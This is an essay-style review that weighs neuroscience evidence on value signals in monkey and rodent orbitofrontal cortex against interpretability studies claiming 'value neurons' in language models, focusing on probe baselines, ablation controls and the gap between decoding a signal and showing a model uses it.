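Networks have so many units that circular selection is easy. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers of 8,192 numbers, or 655,360 in all. If these were independent of one another and of value, the strongest correlation with value across 100 prompts would still be about 0.45 in size. A researcher who picks the units with the largest probe weights and calls them "value neurons" needs new prompts to test how well they predict value. A probe can also overfit, because with as many weights as training prompts it can usually reproduce any set of labels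 exactly, including random ones.

Researchers also choose the layer, the word at which to read the hidden state and the type of probe. If they choose the combination that does best on the test data, the reported score will be too high. Gilg and colleagues used separate sets of tasks for training, tuning and testing, which guards against this. Researchers can also publish results for every layer, so readers can see whether a signal appears across many layers or only in the best one.

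Language-model datasets often contain many versions of the same prompt, even when none is repeated exactly. "Write a poem about spring" and "Write a spring poem" are nearly the same item, and a probe that has learned the score of one can reproduce it for the other. Similarities in topic and length cause the same problem more broadly. If a model tends to choose short assignments over long ones, a probe can predict some of its preferences from the number of words.

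### How good is a score of 0.6?

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found points of apparent brain activity. The activity disappeared when they corrected for the number of points they had tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that research on neural networks has similar problems, because probes and other popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

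An untrained network has learned nothing, but it still turns different words into different hidden states. A probe can therefore learn for itself that "holiday" goes with high scores and "funeral" with low ones. Running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network being studied shows how much a probe can achieve this way. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a related check, the control task, in which they gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. If a probe learns arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, we can learn little about the network from its success on the real ones.

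An untrained network is an easy baseline to beat, though. Training teaches a language model a great deal about topics, so a probe that reads only the topic will probably do better on the trained model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe with two reference points that depend on the question. The floor is the best score possible from simple information that the researcher wants to rule out, such as the topic. The ceiling is the best score possible from everything the model was given. The result is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

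share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a probe for value has an R² of 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.8. The probe recovers a third of the gap between the topic's R² and the ceiling if the topic alone gives 0.5, and 71% of the gap if the topic alone gives 0.1.

Garg tested this on small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each network received the results and sampling errors of several studies and had to estimate the overall effect. Weighting the studies correctly also required estimating how much the true effect varied between them. The probe's target was the total weight of the evidence, and the floor was the best prediction of it from the sampling errors alone.

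| Data | Floor | Probe | Ceiling | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Different from the training data | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 82% |

Although the probe's score fell by more than a third on the unfamiliar data, the network still represented about the same share of the available information about the target. The unfamiliar data contained less of that information, so the highest possible score fell even further than the probe's.

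Garg could calculate the floor and ceiling exactly in this experiment because he had designed the data. For real language models, researchers have to estimate them, and too low an estimate of the ceiling makes the probe look better than it is. Garg also revisited four well-known claims about what language models represent: where places are, the position in a game of Othello, whether a statement is true, and which demographic groups a user belongs to. Some of the claims held up against a floor calculated from the input text, but the text largely explained others.

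The text encoder that Gilg and colleagues used as a comparison is a floor of this kind. Their work also needs a ceiling, because they estimated the model's utilities from a limited number of choices. The reliability formula that Vul and colleagues applied to brain scans can give one. If utilities fitted to two separate sets of choices correlate at 0.8, even a perfect value signal would correlate at only √0.8 ≈ 0.89 with the utilities from either set. Hidden states add no measurement error, since a researcher can read them exactly.

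### Predicting a right answer from the question

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict whether a language model would answer a question correctly, using its hidden state after it had read the question but before it began its answer. Probes trained on trivia questions also worked on other factual questions, and did better than the model's stated confidence. They worked less well on questions that needed mathematical reasoning.

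If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, the probability of answering correctly is the state value at the end of the question. The probes may therefore have found something close to state value, or they may have found features that make a question difficult, such as an obscure name. Their poor transfer to mathematics is some evidence for the second explanation, because a general signal of expected success should work there too. A predictor that sees only the text of the question would be a suitable baseline for the probes.

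These probes also complicate the finding that Han and colleagues' reward vector responds more to correct answers than to incorrect ones. Easy questions get more correct answers, so a vector that tracked only how easy a question is would show the same difference. Grouping the answers by confidence, as Han and colleagues did, removes part of this effect. A stricter test would sample many answers to each question and compare the model's right and wrong answers to the same question. Difficulty would then be the same for both, so it could not explain any remaining difference.

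## Is the signal used to make the choice?

A signal in a brain or a network could track value accurately without affecting choices. To show that a system chooses by value, researchers need separate evidence that they can decode value from some activity, that later parts of the system take this activity as input, and that changing it changes choices in the way a change in value would.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, use an example from human vision to show that one of the first two claims can be true without the other. Researchers can decode what kind of object a person is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. Hu and colleagues also distinguish a part's causal relevance, meaning that changing the part changes behaviour, from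 its causal role, meaning the job it does. For example, cutting a car's fuel line shows that the line affects the car's speed, but not that it measures speed.

A few studies of language models now test these claims separately. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) maps where Gemma-2-9B represents pain and pleasure during a simple choice, and separately examines where that information affects the decision. The two can differ, as they did for the preference vector. It could push Gemma's choices almost all the way in either direction, but removing it changed hardly any of them.

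### Electric current in the monkey OFC

The most specific evidence that a brain uses its value signals to make choices comes from electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC). Offer value cells adapt to the range of values on offer, so the same increase in firing represents more value when the range is wider. Suppose a cell's firing can rise by at most 20 spikes per second, and the value of juice A ranges up to 6 in a session while that of juice B ranges up to 3. If a current adds 2 spikes per second to every cell, the increase represents 2/20 × 6 = 0.6 units of value in the juice A cells but only 2/20 × 3 = 0.3 units in the juice B cells. A monkey that was indifferent between two offers should then choose A, or B if the experimenter swaps the ranges.

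Camillo Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory tested this in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020). As predicted, moderate currents biased monkeys towards whichever juice had the wider range. This is hard to explain as a general disturbance, because a distracted or uncomfortable monkey would have no reason to favour that juice. The result therefore supports all three claims, at least for this task.

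Stronger currents had a different effect. The table also includes the later experiment by Ballesta and colleagues, who used much weaker ones.

| Current (microamperes) | Bias towards the juice with the wider range | More variable choices |
|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | No | Yes, if applied during the second offer |
| 25–50 | Yes, strongest at 50 | No |
| 125 | No | Yes, if applied during the second offer |

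Ballesta and colleagues used the weak currents to test whether the OFC also compares the values. Choices can become more variable because the values are noisier, the comparison is noisier, or the animal carries out its decision less reliably. They showed the monkey one offer and then the other, so it had to evaluate each offer as it appeared but could compare them only after seeing the second.

Choices became more variable in the 42 sessions with current during the second offer, but not in the 49 sessions with current during the first. The relative value of the two juices stayed about the same, so the current had apparently not changed the values. It also didn't make the monkeys respond more slowly, fail more trials, repeat their last choice more often or favour one side. At 125 microamperes, the current may have spread to nerve fibres that connect other regions, but that is unlikely at 5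 to 15 microamperes.

The timing fits a role in comparison, but the monkey also had to remember the first offer while looking at the second, and the current may have disturbed that memory. A bigger worry is that choices became more variable at the weakest and strongest currents but not at those in between. Ballesta and colleagues speculate that weak currents mainly excite inhibitory cells and so upset a balance that the comparison needs, whereas strong currents disrupt cells and fibres in other ways. A theory with a different mechanism for each level of current can fit many results. The bias at moderate currents is more convincing because its direction follows from how the cells fire.

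### Silencing the OFC in mice and rats

Stimulation can show that a signal can influence choices, but researchers have to remove the signal to find out whether the animal needs it to choose. Kuwabara and colleagues silenced part of the OFC in seven mice by shining light on inhibitory cells made sensitive to it. This was the experiment in which the rate of exchange between juices became erratic. In two of the mice, inhibitory cells throughout the brain were sensitive to light, so the light might have silenced neighbouring regions too. In the other five, only cells in the target area were sensitive, and the effect was the same. The light did not affect choices in three further mice without light-sensitive cells, so seeing the light does not explain the result.

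When the region was silent, the mice fell back on simpler habits, such as taking the same juice as last time or licking on the same side. They evidently needed the region for this task, but the experiment cannot show whether they lost the values, the ability to compare them, or something else the task requires.

*Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (Gore, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) found that rats also needed the OFC for an economic task. They also needed the dorsomedial striatum, which receives input from the OFC and showed very similar activity. This bears on the second claim, that other parts of the brain read the signal, because the dorsomedial striatum is likely to be one of them.

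In other experiments, however, Geoffrey Schoenbaum's laboratory silenced the lateral OFC while rats chose between goods, and their choices did not change. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, then silenced the medial OFC in the same task, again without effect. To check that the silencing had worked, they gave the same rats a task in which each reward takes more work than the last. Silencing the medial OFC disrupted the rats' behaviour in that task.

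Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody (2022) proposed that the OFC's values support learning rather than directly driving choice. A reinforcement learner can use values both to choose between actions and to calculate the prediction errors it learns from. Miller and his colleagues separated these uses by giving rats a two-stage task. The rat first chose between two ports, and each choice usually led to a particular second port, where it might receive water. The rat needed the values of the first two ports to choose between them, and the value of the second port it reached to learn from the outcome. OFC neurons mainly tracked the value of the second port, and the effects of silencing the region matched a model in which it contributes to learning but not directly to choice.

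### Species, practice or task?

Kuwabara and colleagues considered whether rodents and primates might make economic decisions differently. A species difference can't be the whole explanation, since their own mice needed the OFC and so did Gore and colleagues' rats. The exact area may matter, because Gore and colleagues silenced the ventrolateral part of the OFC, and laboratories may draw its boundaries differently.

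Practice is another possible explanation. A rat that has seen the same offers many times could learn what to do for each one without evaluating them. Schoenbaum's laboratory tested this in 2020 and found that silencing the lateral OFC impaired rats when they first chose between two familiar foods that they had never seen paired. Silencing it did not impair them when a familiar pair was offered in new amounts. The region may therefore matter more for working out how much one good is worth relative to another than for using that relative value in later choices. But the monkeys were also highly practised, and stimulation still affected their choices.

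The tasks also require different kinds of value. In the juice experiments, a symbol or smell indicates a new amount on every trial, so the animal has to work out the value during the trial. In the two-stage task, the animal learns the values from recent rewards. The OFC could contribute directly to the first kind of choice, but to the second only through learning.

A more radical explanation is that the OFC represents the structure of the task. In 2014 Robert Wilson, Yael Niv and colleagues proposed that it keeps track of which situation the animal is in, especially when the animal cannot see this directly. Different situations are worth different amounts, so researchers could still decode value from such a region. Silencing it should cause confusion in some tasks but have no effect in familiar ones where everything is visible. This could explain both the erratic mice and the unaffected rats,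 but not why electrical current shifts choices towards the juice with the wider range. On present evidence, value signals in the monkey OFC can influence choices between juices, but rats can make some economic choices without the region.

### How a lesion can mislead

Hu and colleagues describe a problem with sudden silencing that researchers discovered in zebra finches. When researchers silence one region involved in song, the bird immediately stops singing normally, but if they permanently destroy the same region, the bird's singing suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden loss disrupts healthy downstream circuits that normally receive input from the region. A researcher who did only the first experiment might conclude that the region generates part of the song.

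The same thing could have happened in the mice, because Kuwabara and colleagues silenced the OFC suddenly and only on some trials. Silencing it may have disrupted the striatum and made choices erratic, even if the striatum normally makes them without the OFC's help. A permanent lesion would test this, but the result would still be ambiguous if the mice recovered, because they might have learned another way to choose.

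A signal that contributes to a choice can also seem unimportant when it is removed, because another part of the system compensates. Hu and colleagues describe a study in which researchers briefly silenced an area of the mouse cortex that prepares movements. When they silenced it on one side of the brain, its activity quickly returned to normal. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover in time for the movement, which suggests that in the first case the intact side had restored the other. Similarly, when researchers remove some of a language model's attention heads, the components that carry information between words, later parts of the network partly make up for the loss. This may be why Gemma hardly needed the preference vector.

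Even a lesion with a very specific effect may not reveal a function. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) simulated an early computer chip running three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and disabled its transistors one at a time. Disabling some of them stopped one game and left the other two running. Engineers know that the chip's transistors perform basic operations such as adding numbers. One game depended on an operation that the other two could do without, which a neuroscientist might have mistaken for evidence that some transistors were specific to that game.

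### "Value neurons" in a language model

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) raises all these problems. It reports that a small set of "value neurons" represents how likely a model is to succeed, and that removing them ruins the model's reasoning. A "neuron" here is a coordinate, one of the numbers in a hidden state. Most of the experiments used versions of Qwen-2.5 trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems.

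The probe was trained using temporal-difference errors to estimate state value as the model wrote its answer, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. It was a small two-layer network, which can detect more complicated patterns than a linear probe.

Xu and colleagues then tested the probe on new questions, using the hidden state at the end of each question, before the model had written anything. They measured the probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a question the model will get right higher than one it will get wrong. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

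To find out how many coordinates the probe needed, the researchers ranked the coordinates by the total size of the weights connecting each one to the probe, then removed the lowest-ranked ones without retraining the probe. The AUC stayed about the same, or rose slightly, until fewer than 1% of the coordinates were left. The pattern held for several datasets, for models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and for Llama, Gemma and Phi models as well as Qwen. On one set of mathematics problems, the pruned probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.47 with how often the model solved each problem in 32 attempts. The correlation was 0.46 for a linear probe that used every coordinate and only 0.08 for the model's stated confidence.

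Pruning shows that a few coordinates are enough to predict success about as well as the whole hidden state, but the other 99% may contain the same information. To test whether the information is concentrated in the top 1%, researchers would have to remove those coordinates and train a new probe on the rest.

The same coordinates also tended to come up in related models. Xu and colleagues compared the original Qwen-2.5-7B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. A hidden state in this model has 3,584 coordinates, so the top 1% is about 36. The reported overlap works out to about 16 shared coordinates, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. This suggests that reinforcement learning did not create the pattern. But some coordinates may be prominent in any probe because they have unusually large values or vary more than others. Researchers could test this by training a probe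 to predict something unrelated to success and checking whether it selects the same coordinates.

### A baseline of question length

A comparison in the latest version of the study weakens the case for calling these coordinates value neurons. Xu and colleagues trained a value probe for Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

| Predictor of a correct answer | AUC |
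|---|---|
| Probability of the first word of the answer | 0.570 |
| The model's stated confidence | 0.640 |
| Linear probe on all coordinates | 0.641 |
| Length of the question | 0.661 |
| Value neurons | 0.692 |

The value neurons scored highest, but the number of words in the question scored almost as high. Question length scored 0.161 above 0.5 and the value neurons scored 0.192 above it, so length alone achieved 84% of the value neurons' margin. Longer word problems tend to have more steps, and a network could register length or difficulty without estimating its own chance of success. The test was hard for the probe because it had to transfer to a different kind of problem. It would still be useful to know how well the probe separates right from wrong answers among questions of the same length.

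On another set of mathematics problems, the AUC was mostly above 0.8 at the end of the model's answer. By then the hidden state reflects the whole solution, so it may contain a judgement of the solution's quality. It may also contain simpler clues, such as the solution's length or signs of hesitation.

### What did the ablation remove?

In an ablation experiment, Xu and colleagues zeroed the top 1% of coordinates in a single layer of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, then gave the model 500 competition problems. The unmodified model solves 75.2% of them.

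| Layer | Top 1% of value neurons removed | Random 1% removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% |

The coordinates that the probe relies on clearly affect the model's mathematics, but the random comparison is a weak control. Suppose five coordinates in a layer are essential to the network for reasons unrelated to value. A random 1% of the layer's coordinates has only about a 5% chance of including any of them, so random ablation would nearly always look harmless.

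In the latest version, Xu and colleagues therefore compare value neurons with four features that other researchers have found to be unusual or fragile. Massive activations are a few numbers in the hidden state that are far larger than the rest. Super weights are individual weights that some models depend on heavily. Rogue dimensions are coordinates that dominate measurements of how similar two hidden states are. Attention sinks are words, often the first in a text, that receive much of the model's attention regardless of their meaning. The table shows the model's accuracy after each intervention in layer 2.

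| Intervention | Competition mathematics | School word problems | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 93.0% | 82.2% |
| Massive activations | 76.0% | 91.6% | 83.0% |
| Super weights | 74.6% | 91.2% | 80.4% |
| Rogue dimensions | 65.8% | 81.6% | 79.8% |
| Attention sink | 73.2% | 93.0% | 81.6% |
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 52.8% | 66.2% |

These controls make it unlikely that the probe had found one of the known weak points, at least in layer 2. They are weaker evidence about layer 5, where the damage was greatest. They also don't include coordinates that are as large and as important to later layers as the value neurons but don't predict success. Researchers could look for such coordinates by training the same kind of probe to predict question length, then remove its top 1% of coordinates. If accuracy fell just as far, the collapse from removing the value neurons would not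 be evidence about value.

We can infer little from a collapse in performance alone. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling three of more than 1.1 billion neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model reduced its scores to zero on tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and mathematics. Those three neurons could not plausibly contain all these abilities. The damage Xu and colleagues caused in layer 2 was more selective, since the model still answered two-thirds of the science questions.

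Xu and colleagues also compare reasoning with factual recall, which the ablation impaired less. This makes general damage a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because small errors accumulate over a long solution. If a mathematics problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 97.2% of the time, it will solve about 75% of such problems. If ablation lowers its accuracy on each step to 90.5%, it will solve only about 37%, which matches the result for layer 2. The same damage would lower accuracy on a one-step factual question by less than 7 percentage points.

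The coordinates might also be part of what the model uses to reason. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models by removing neurons that mattered for one of 46 tasks and measuring the effect on each of the others. Removing neurons needed for formal reasoning, such as arithmetic, logic and programming, mainly damaged other formal reasoning tasks. So a model can selectively lose reasoning ability without losing a value signal. But this explanation does not fit the coordinates' location very well, because Xu and colleagues removed them from layers 2 to 5, and the 2026 study found only language neurons in early layers. Damage that early may have affected how the model processes the text of the question.

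It would help to know what kinds of mistakes the model made, because an accuracy score doesn't distinguish a bad strategy from gibberish. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021), researchers removed neurons that a probe had ranked as important for a grammatical property. Removing hundreds usually had no effect. Removing 80–90% caused many errors, but most consisted of nonsensical punctuation. When the researchers instead shifted the activity of a few neurons, the errors were closer to what they had expected. Shifting the activity of the value neurons in Qwen up or down would similarly be more informative than setting it to zero.

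A mathematician who loses her sense of how well a proof is going can still add and multiply, but she may persist with a hopeless approach or abandon a good one. Similarly, if these coordinates carry an estimate of success, making that estimate wrongly low should lead the model to check its work more often, change methods or give up. Jiang and colleagues found an effect of this type, reduced self-correction, in another Qwen model. A fall to 1.2% accuracy is larger and less specific than we would expect from losing such an estimate.

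The collapse also doesn't show that the ablation removed the estimate. Other coordinates may carry it too, or a later layer may compute it again. Xu and colleagues could check this by training a new probe on the later layers of the damaged model. In Hu and colleagues' terms, the ablation establishes causal relevance but not causal role. The monkeys' bias toward the wider-range juice is better evidence of a causal role because the value theory predicted which juice the current would favour.

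### "Dopamine neurons" and an error threshold

Xu and colleagues also looked for neurons that represent reward prediction errors. In the first version of the study, from February 2026, they picked problems where the probe had been badly wrong and selected 50 coordinates per layer that were active when the model unexpectedly succeeded and quiet when it unexpectedly failed. Their main example was coordinate 1,517 in layer 5 of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one solution, its activity jumped when the model reached a key intermediate result and again at the final answer. In another, it fell while the model made a mistake.

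The coordinate was chosen because it behaves this way, so the examples illustrate the pattern more than they test it. The same coordinate was again among the top 50 in its layer on a second set of problems, which is better evidence that the pattern is stable. But a coordinate that marks the statement of an important result, whether or not the model was surprised, might behave the same way.

The latest version includes a quantitative test. Xu and colleagues averaged activity over each paragraph of the solution and kept only steps where the prediction error was larger than 0.3 in either direction. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average rank correlation was 0.281, which is fairly weak. They also tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which gave lower correlations of 0.152, 0.267 and 0.193.

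A threshold like this can raise a correlation by itself if researchers apply it to the test data, because it discards the small errors and keeps the large ones. Suppose prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a neuron's activity has a correlation of 0.15 with them. Among errors larger than 0.3 in either direction, the correlation rises to about 0.29, although the neuron is no more informative than before. This effect would not explain the drop at a threshold of 0.4, but few errors are that large, so the estimate there may be less reliable.

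Until the final reward, the prediction error is just the change in the probe's value estimate from one step to the next, and the probe computes that estimate from the network's hidden states. A coordinate that influences the estimate, or varies with one that does, may therefore correlate with the error even if the network never computes an error. Dopamine researchers have an easier task because they can calculate the expected error from rewards and cues they control.

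To connect the two kinds of neuron, Xu and colleagues removed the top 20% of value neurons from earlier layers. The peaks and troughs of coordinate 1,517 moved, while removing a random 20% had little effect. We would expect this result if the coordinate subtracts one value from another, but also if the removal disrupted the whole network. Such disruption is plausible because removing just 1% of value neurons from one layer had already severely impaired the smaller model.

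The signal can still help improve a model's answers. Xu and colleagues used a probe based on the dopamine neurons to guide a search through possible solution steps on school word problems. Llama-3.1-8B solved 94.4% of the problems this way, compared with 90.7% without guidance and 92.8% with another method of scoring steps. The hidden states therefore contain useful information, but a search program outside the model read it, so the result does not show that the model itself uses it.

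### A more cautious second account

In the first version of the study, Xu and colleagues called the top 1% of coordinates "vital for the model's reasoning capabilities" and compared their removal only with random ablation. In the latest version, they describe the ablation results as preliminary and say that the terms "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons" are analogies that do not establish a biological correspondence. They have not tested models with more than 32 billion parameters, or tasks without a clear reward, such as open-ended writing.

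They also name two unresolved problems with the ablation. The probe may select different coordinates when the model generates new answers to the same questions, and the coordinates it selects may simply hold large numbers. The comparison with massive activations doesn't rule out the second problem, because a coordinate can be larger than average without being among the few extreme ones.

In the same passage, Xu and colleagues thank Nell Watson for an independent replication. She pre-registered it, committing to her methods before seeing the results. They say it improved their understanding of their own findings, but they don't say whether it reproduced the collapse.

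## Can a system choose well without computing values?

Hayden and Niv accept that a brain can compute values when it needs to, but argue that it often learns directly which action to take. Researchers looking for value neurons usually assume instead that a good chooser works out what each option is worth and takes the best. If Hayden and Niv are right, a brain or a network could choose very well even though nothing inside it matches the researcher's value variable.

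### An actor that keeps no record of payoffs

Their main example comes from actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning method. The critic learns the state value, the reward to expect from the current situation. The actor has a weight for each action, and a higher weight makes that action more likely. After each action, the method compares the outcome with the critic's prediction to get a reward prediction error. A positive error raises that action's weight, and a negative error lowers it.

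Suppose four actions give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. At first the actor takes them equally often, so the critic learns to predict the average, 2.25 drops. The first action then produces an error of −1.25 and the third an error of +0.75, so the actor shifts towards the third. As the actor's choices improve, the critic's prediction rises towards 3, and the second action now produces an error of almost −1. The third and fourth actions give the same amount, but chance strengthens one of them more, and the actor then takes it more often and strengthens it further.

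Training may end with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. This actor earns as much juice as possible, but nobody could recover the payoffs from its weights, since the actions that pay 1, 2 and 3 drops can all have a weight of zero. The critic doesn't hold the missing values either, because it computes only one number, the value of the whole situation.

A researcher could still mistake such weights for values. Hayden and Niv suggest that partway through training the weights might be 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2. These correlate with the payoffs at 0.67, even though they put the fourth action far below the third. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found the same problem when their simulated policy neurons passed the standard test for action values.

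A 2011 experiment by Jian Li and Nathaniel Daw seems to fit direct policy learning. People chose between two options and then saw what both had paid. Someone who learns values would update each option's value from its own outcome, so if both paid, both values should rise. But people's choices, and prediction-error signals in the basal ganglia (a group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum), suggested that they updated the two options in opposite directions, as if adjusting a single preference between them.

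In 2015 Stefano Palminteri and colleagues had people learn which was the better of two rewarding options and which was the better of two punishing ones. Suppose the rewarding options give a 75% and a 25% chance of winning a euro, and the punishing options a 75% and a 25% chance of losing one. The worse rewarding option is worth +0.25 euros on average and the better punishing option −0.25. When people later chose between options like these two, they tended to take the punishing one. A policy learner would do the same, because that option was the right choice in its original pair.

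A learner that stores values relative to each pair's average would also prefer the better punishing option to the worse rewarding one. The rewarding pair averages +0.5 and the punishing pair −0.5, so relative to those averages, the worse rewarding option is worth −0.25 and the better punishing option +0.25. The result is therefore evidence against values on a fixed scale, but it doesn't show that people learned no values.

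### Flights and beehives

Hayden and Niv also describe shortcuts that need no value stage. Someone who follows the "priority heuristic" compares the options on one feature, stops if there is a winner, and otherwise moves on to the next feature. A traveller might compare two flights on price and look at the journey time only if the prices are close, so she never has to decide how many dollars an hour is worth. Rules of this kind reproduce many oddities in people's choices between gambles. There is also some direct evidence that people work this way. When they can choose what information to uncover, they tend to compare all the options on one feature before moving to the next.

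A shortcut can also create something that looks like value. When a bee swarm needs a new home, scouts inspect possible sites, which differ in about 20 ways, such as size, wind and safety from predators. Each scout checks only three or four of these, and not very accurately. If the site seems good enough, she returns and signals its quality to the others. Sites with more supporters then attract still more. Support for a site will correlate with its overall quality, although no bee has worked out what that overall quality is.

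The example is less clear for the swarm as a whole. If many scouts each check a different small set of features, their combined signals approximate an average over all 20. One could reasonably call that average a value spread across many bees, similar to the value researchers decode from many neurons that each track it poorly.

### The relativity problem

Hayden and Niv argue that even if the brain computes values, there may be no way to prove it. Suppose the activity of some neurons tracks value perfectly, as far as choices can show. Those neurons could encode the worth of each option, or they could encode preference, which also reflects habit, attention and familiarity. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to observe a case where value and preference differ, which is impossible when choices are the only measure of value. Hayden and Niv call this the neuroeconomic relativity problem,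 because there is no outside reference point for calibrating value.

Tom Schonberg and colleagues have changed which items people choose without changing the items' economic value, for example by drawing more attention to some of them. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) changes too. Either the OFC represents preference rather than value, or the extra attention made the items more valuable to those people, and we cannot tell which from their choices.

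Economists faced the same circularity, as Padoa-Schioppa explains in BJKS Podcast's *89. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa*. If someone takes a glass of water over 100 dollars, an observer can't tell whether he chose badly or was rich and very thirsty. By the 1930s, economists had rebuilt their theory on choices alone.

Recording neurons when an animal has nothing to choose makes the evidence for value signals a little less circular. Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, used two monkeys' choices to find where they were indifferent between gambles. They then showed the monkeys cues for reward size and probability in a task without choices. Amygdala neurons' responses reflected each monkey's own preferences and became equal at its point of indifference. These responses cannot be the result of comparing two offers.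 But the value scale still came from the monkeys' choices, so a lasting fondness for a familiar cue would look the same as value.

The relativity problem is therefore serious for anyone who relies only on how closely a signal follows choices. It is less serious for tests of a signal's form, such as the additivity test with two small drinks and one larger one, because a signal that reflected only a preference between the available offers would not be expected to pass.

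### What the defenders answer

Padoa-Schioppa accepts on the BJKS Podcast that habits and many shortcuts may not require valuation, but he rejects doubts about the neural evidence for values. He also complains that Hayden and Niv invoke "preference signals" without explaining how these would differ from value signals. His complaint is fair when applied to the relativity problem. If a graded signal for each option exists before any comparison and drives the choice, the remaining disagreement is mostly about what to call it. The complaint is weaker when applied to the trained actor, because its weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0 are plainly not values.

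His own theory, the good-based model, holds that the brain assigns values to goods, compares them, and only then selects a movement. Chen and Stuphorn (2015), in *Sequential selection of economic good and action in medial frontal cortex*, found this order in monkeys that chose between gambles by moving their eyes. Neurons in the supplementary eye field, a frontal area involved in eye movements, signalled the chosen gamble about 100 milliseconds before they signalled the eye movement. Monkey OFC responses typically don't depend on an offer's location, which also fits the theory.

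These results are hard to explain if the brain learns only which movement to make. They don't rule out a policy over goods, such as "take the grape juice", which another circuit then turns into a movement. The offer value cells are better evidence against such a policy. Their firing tracks the amount of one juice on offer even when the monkey chooses the other, whereas a policy over goods only requires a signal for how the two offers compare.

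*Bridging across functional models* (Pessiglione and Daunizeau, 2021) offers a different defense of the idea that the brain computes values. Most models of choice take values as inputs and explain how the best option wins, but in this model value is the output. One layer of units represents an option's features, and a second layer combines them so that a later circuit can read off the value as a weighted sum. This answers the objection that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) reflects what an outcome is rather than its value, because a network that turns features into values must represent both. The model also explains why many OFC neurons fire less as value rises. In simulations set up so that total activity correlated weakly with value, as it does in human recordings, only about half to two-thirds of the single units had a positive correlation.

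Pessiglione and Daunizeau also point out that people can say how much they like an item with no alternative in view, which requires placing it on a scale and not just ranking it. They cite experiments in which OFC activity tracked how much people liked a painting while they were judging its age, although other studies found no such automatic signal. These findings are a good reply to the idea that people construct values only when asked, but they don't show that people consult those values when they choose.

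Damage to the model's second layer distorted the two options in a choice differently, and the model's preferences became circular (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), as they do in some patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex. This makes the theory plausible, but the researchers built values into the model, so it isn't evidence that a chooser without values would behave differently.

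### What a policy reveals about values

For an artificial network, the researcher knows the training rule and can work out how much a policy reveals about values. Suppose training favours actions with high values but also favours variety. Let Q(a) be the value of action a and π(a) its probability. The best policy then maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − τ Σ π(a) log π(a)

The first part is the expected value. The second is the entropy, which is largest when every action is equally likely. The temperature τ sets how much weight the entropy gets.

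At the best policy, shifting a little probability from action b to action a must bring no gain. The gain per unit shifted is

[Q(a) − τ log π(a)] − [Q(b) − τ log π(b)]

Setting this to zero and rearranging gives

log π(a) − log π(b) = (Q(a) − Q(b)) / τ

The difference between two actions' log-probabilities therefore equals the difference between their values, divided by the temperature. The table applies this policy, called soft-optimal, to the four juice actions.

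| Drops | Probability if τ = 1 | Probability if τ = 0.1 | Probability if τ = 1 and every action pays 100 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4% | about one in a billion | 5.4% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 0.002% | 14.7% |
| 3 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% |

The log of 14.7/5.4 is about 1, which at a temperature of 1 recovers the one-drop difference between the first two actions. Adding 100 drops to every action doesn't change the policy, because the formula uses only differences. The policy determines how much better one action is than another, in units of the temperature, but someone who saw only the policy could not tell whether the actor was earning 3 drops or 103. State value depends on that absolute level, so a system can follow this policy without representing how good its situation is.

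The derivation assumes that the temperature is fixed and above zero, that the network can represent the best policy, and that training has reached it. In a task with several steps, Q must also include future rewards and future bonuses for variety. Trained models may not meet these conditions, because training usually stops early and the bonus for variety may be tiny or absent. The actor with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0 had no such bonus, so it could drop an action as good as the one it kept.

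Language model training often penalizes moving away from an earlier version of the model. The formula then applies to the change in each log-probability. Suppose the earlier model gave answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, and the trained model gives each half the time. B must be worth about 2.2τ more than A, even though they are now equally likely, because it took that much extra value to overcome the earlier preference.

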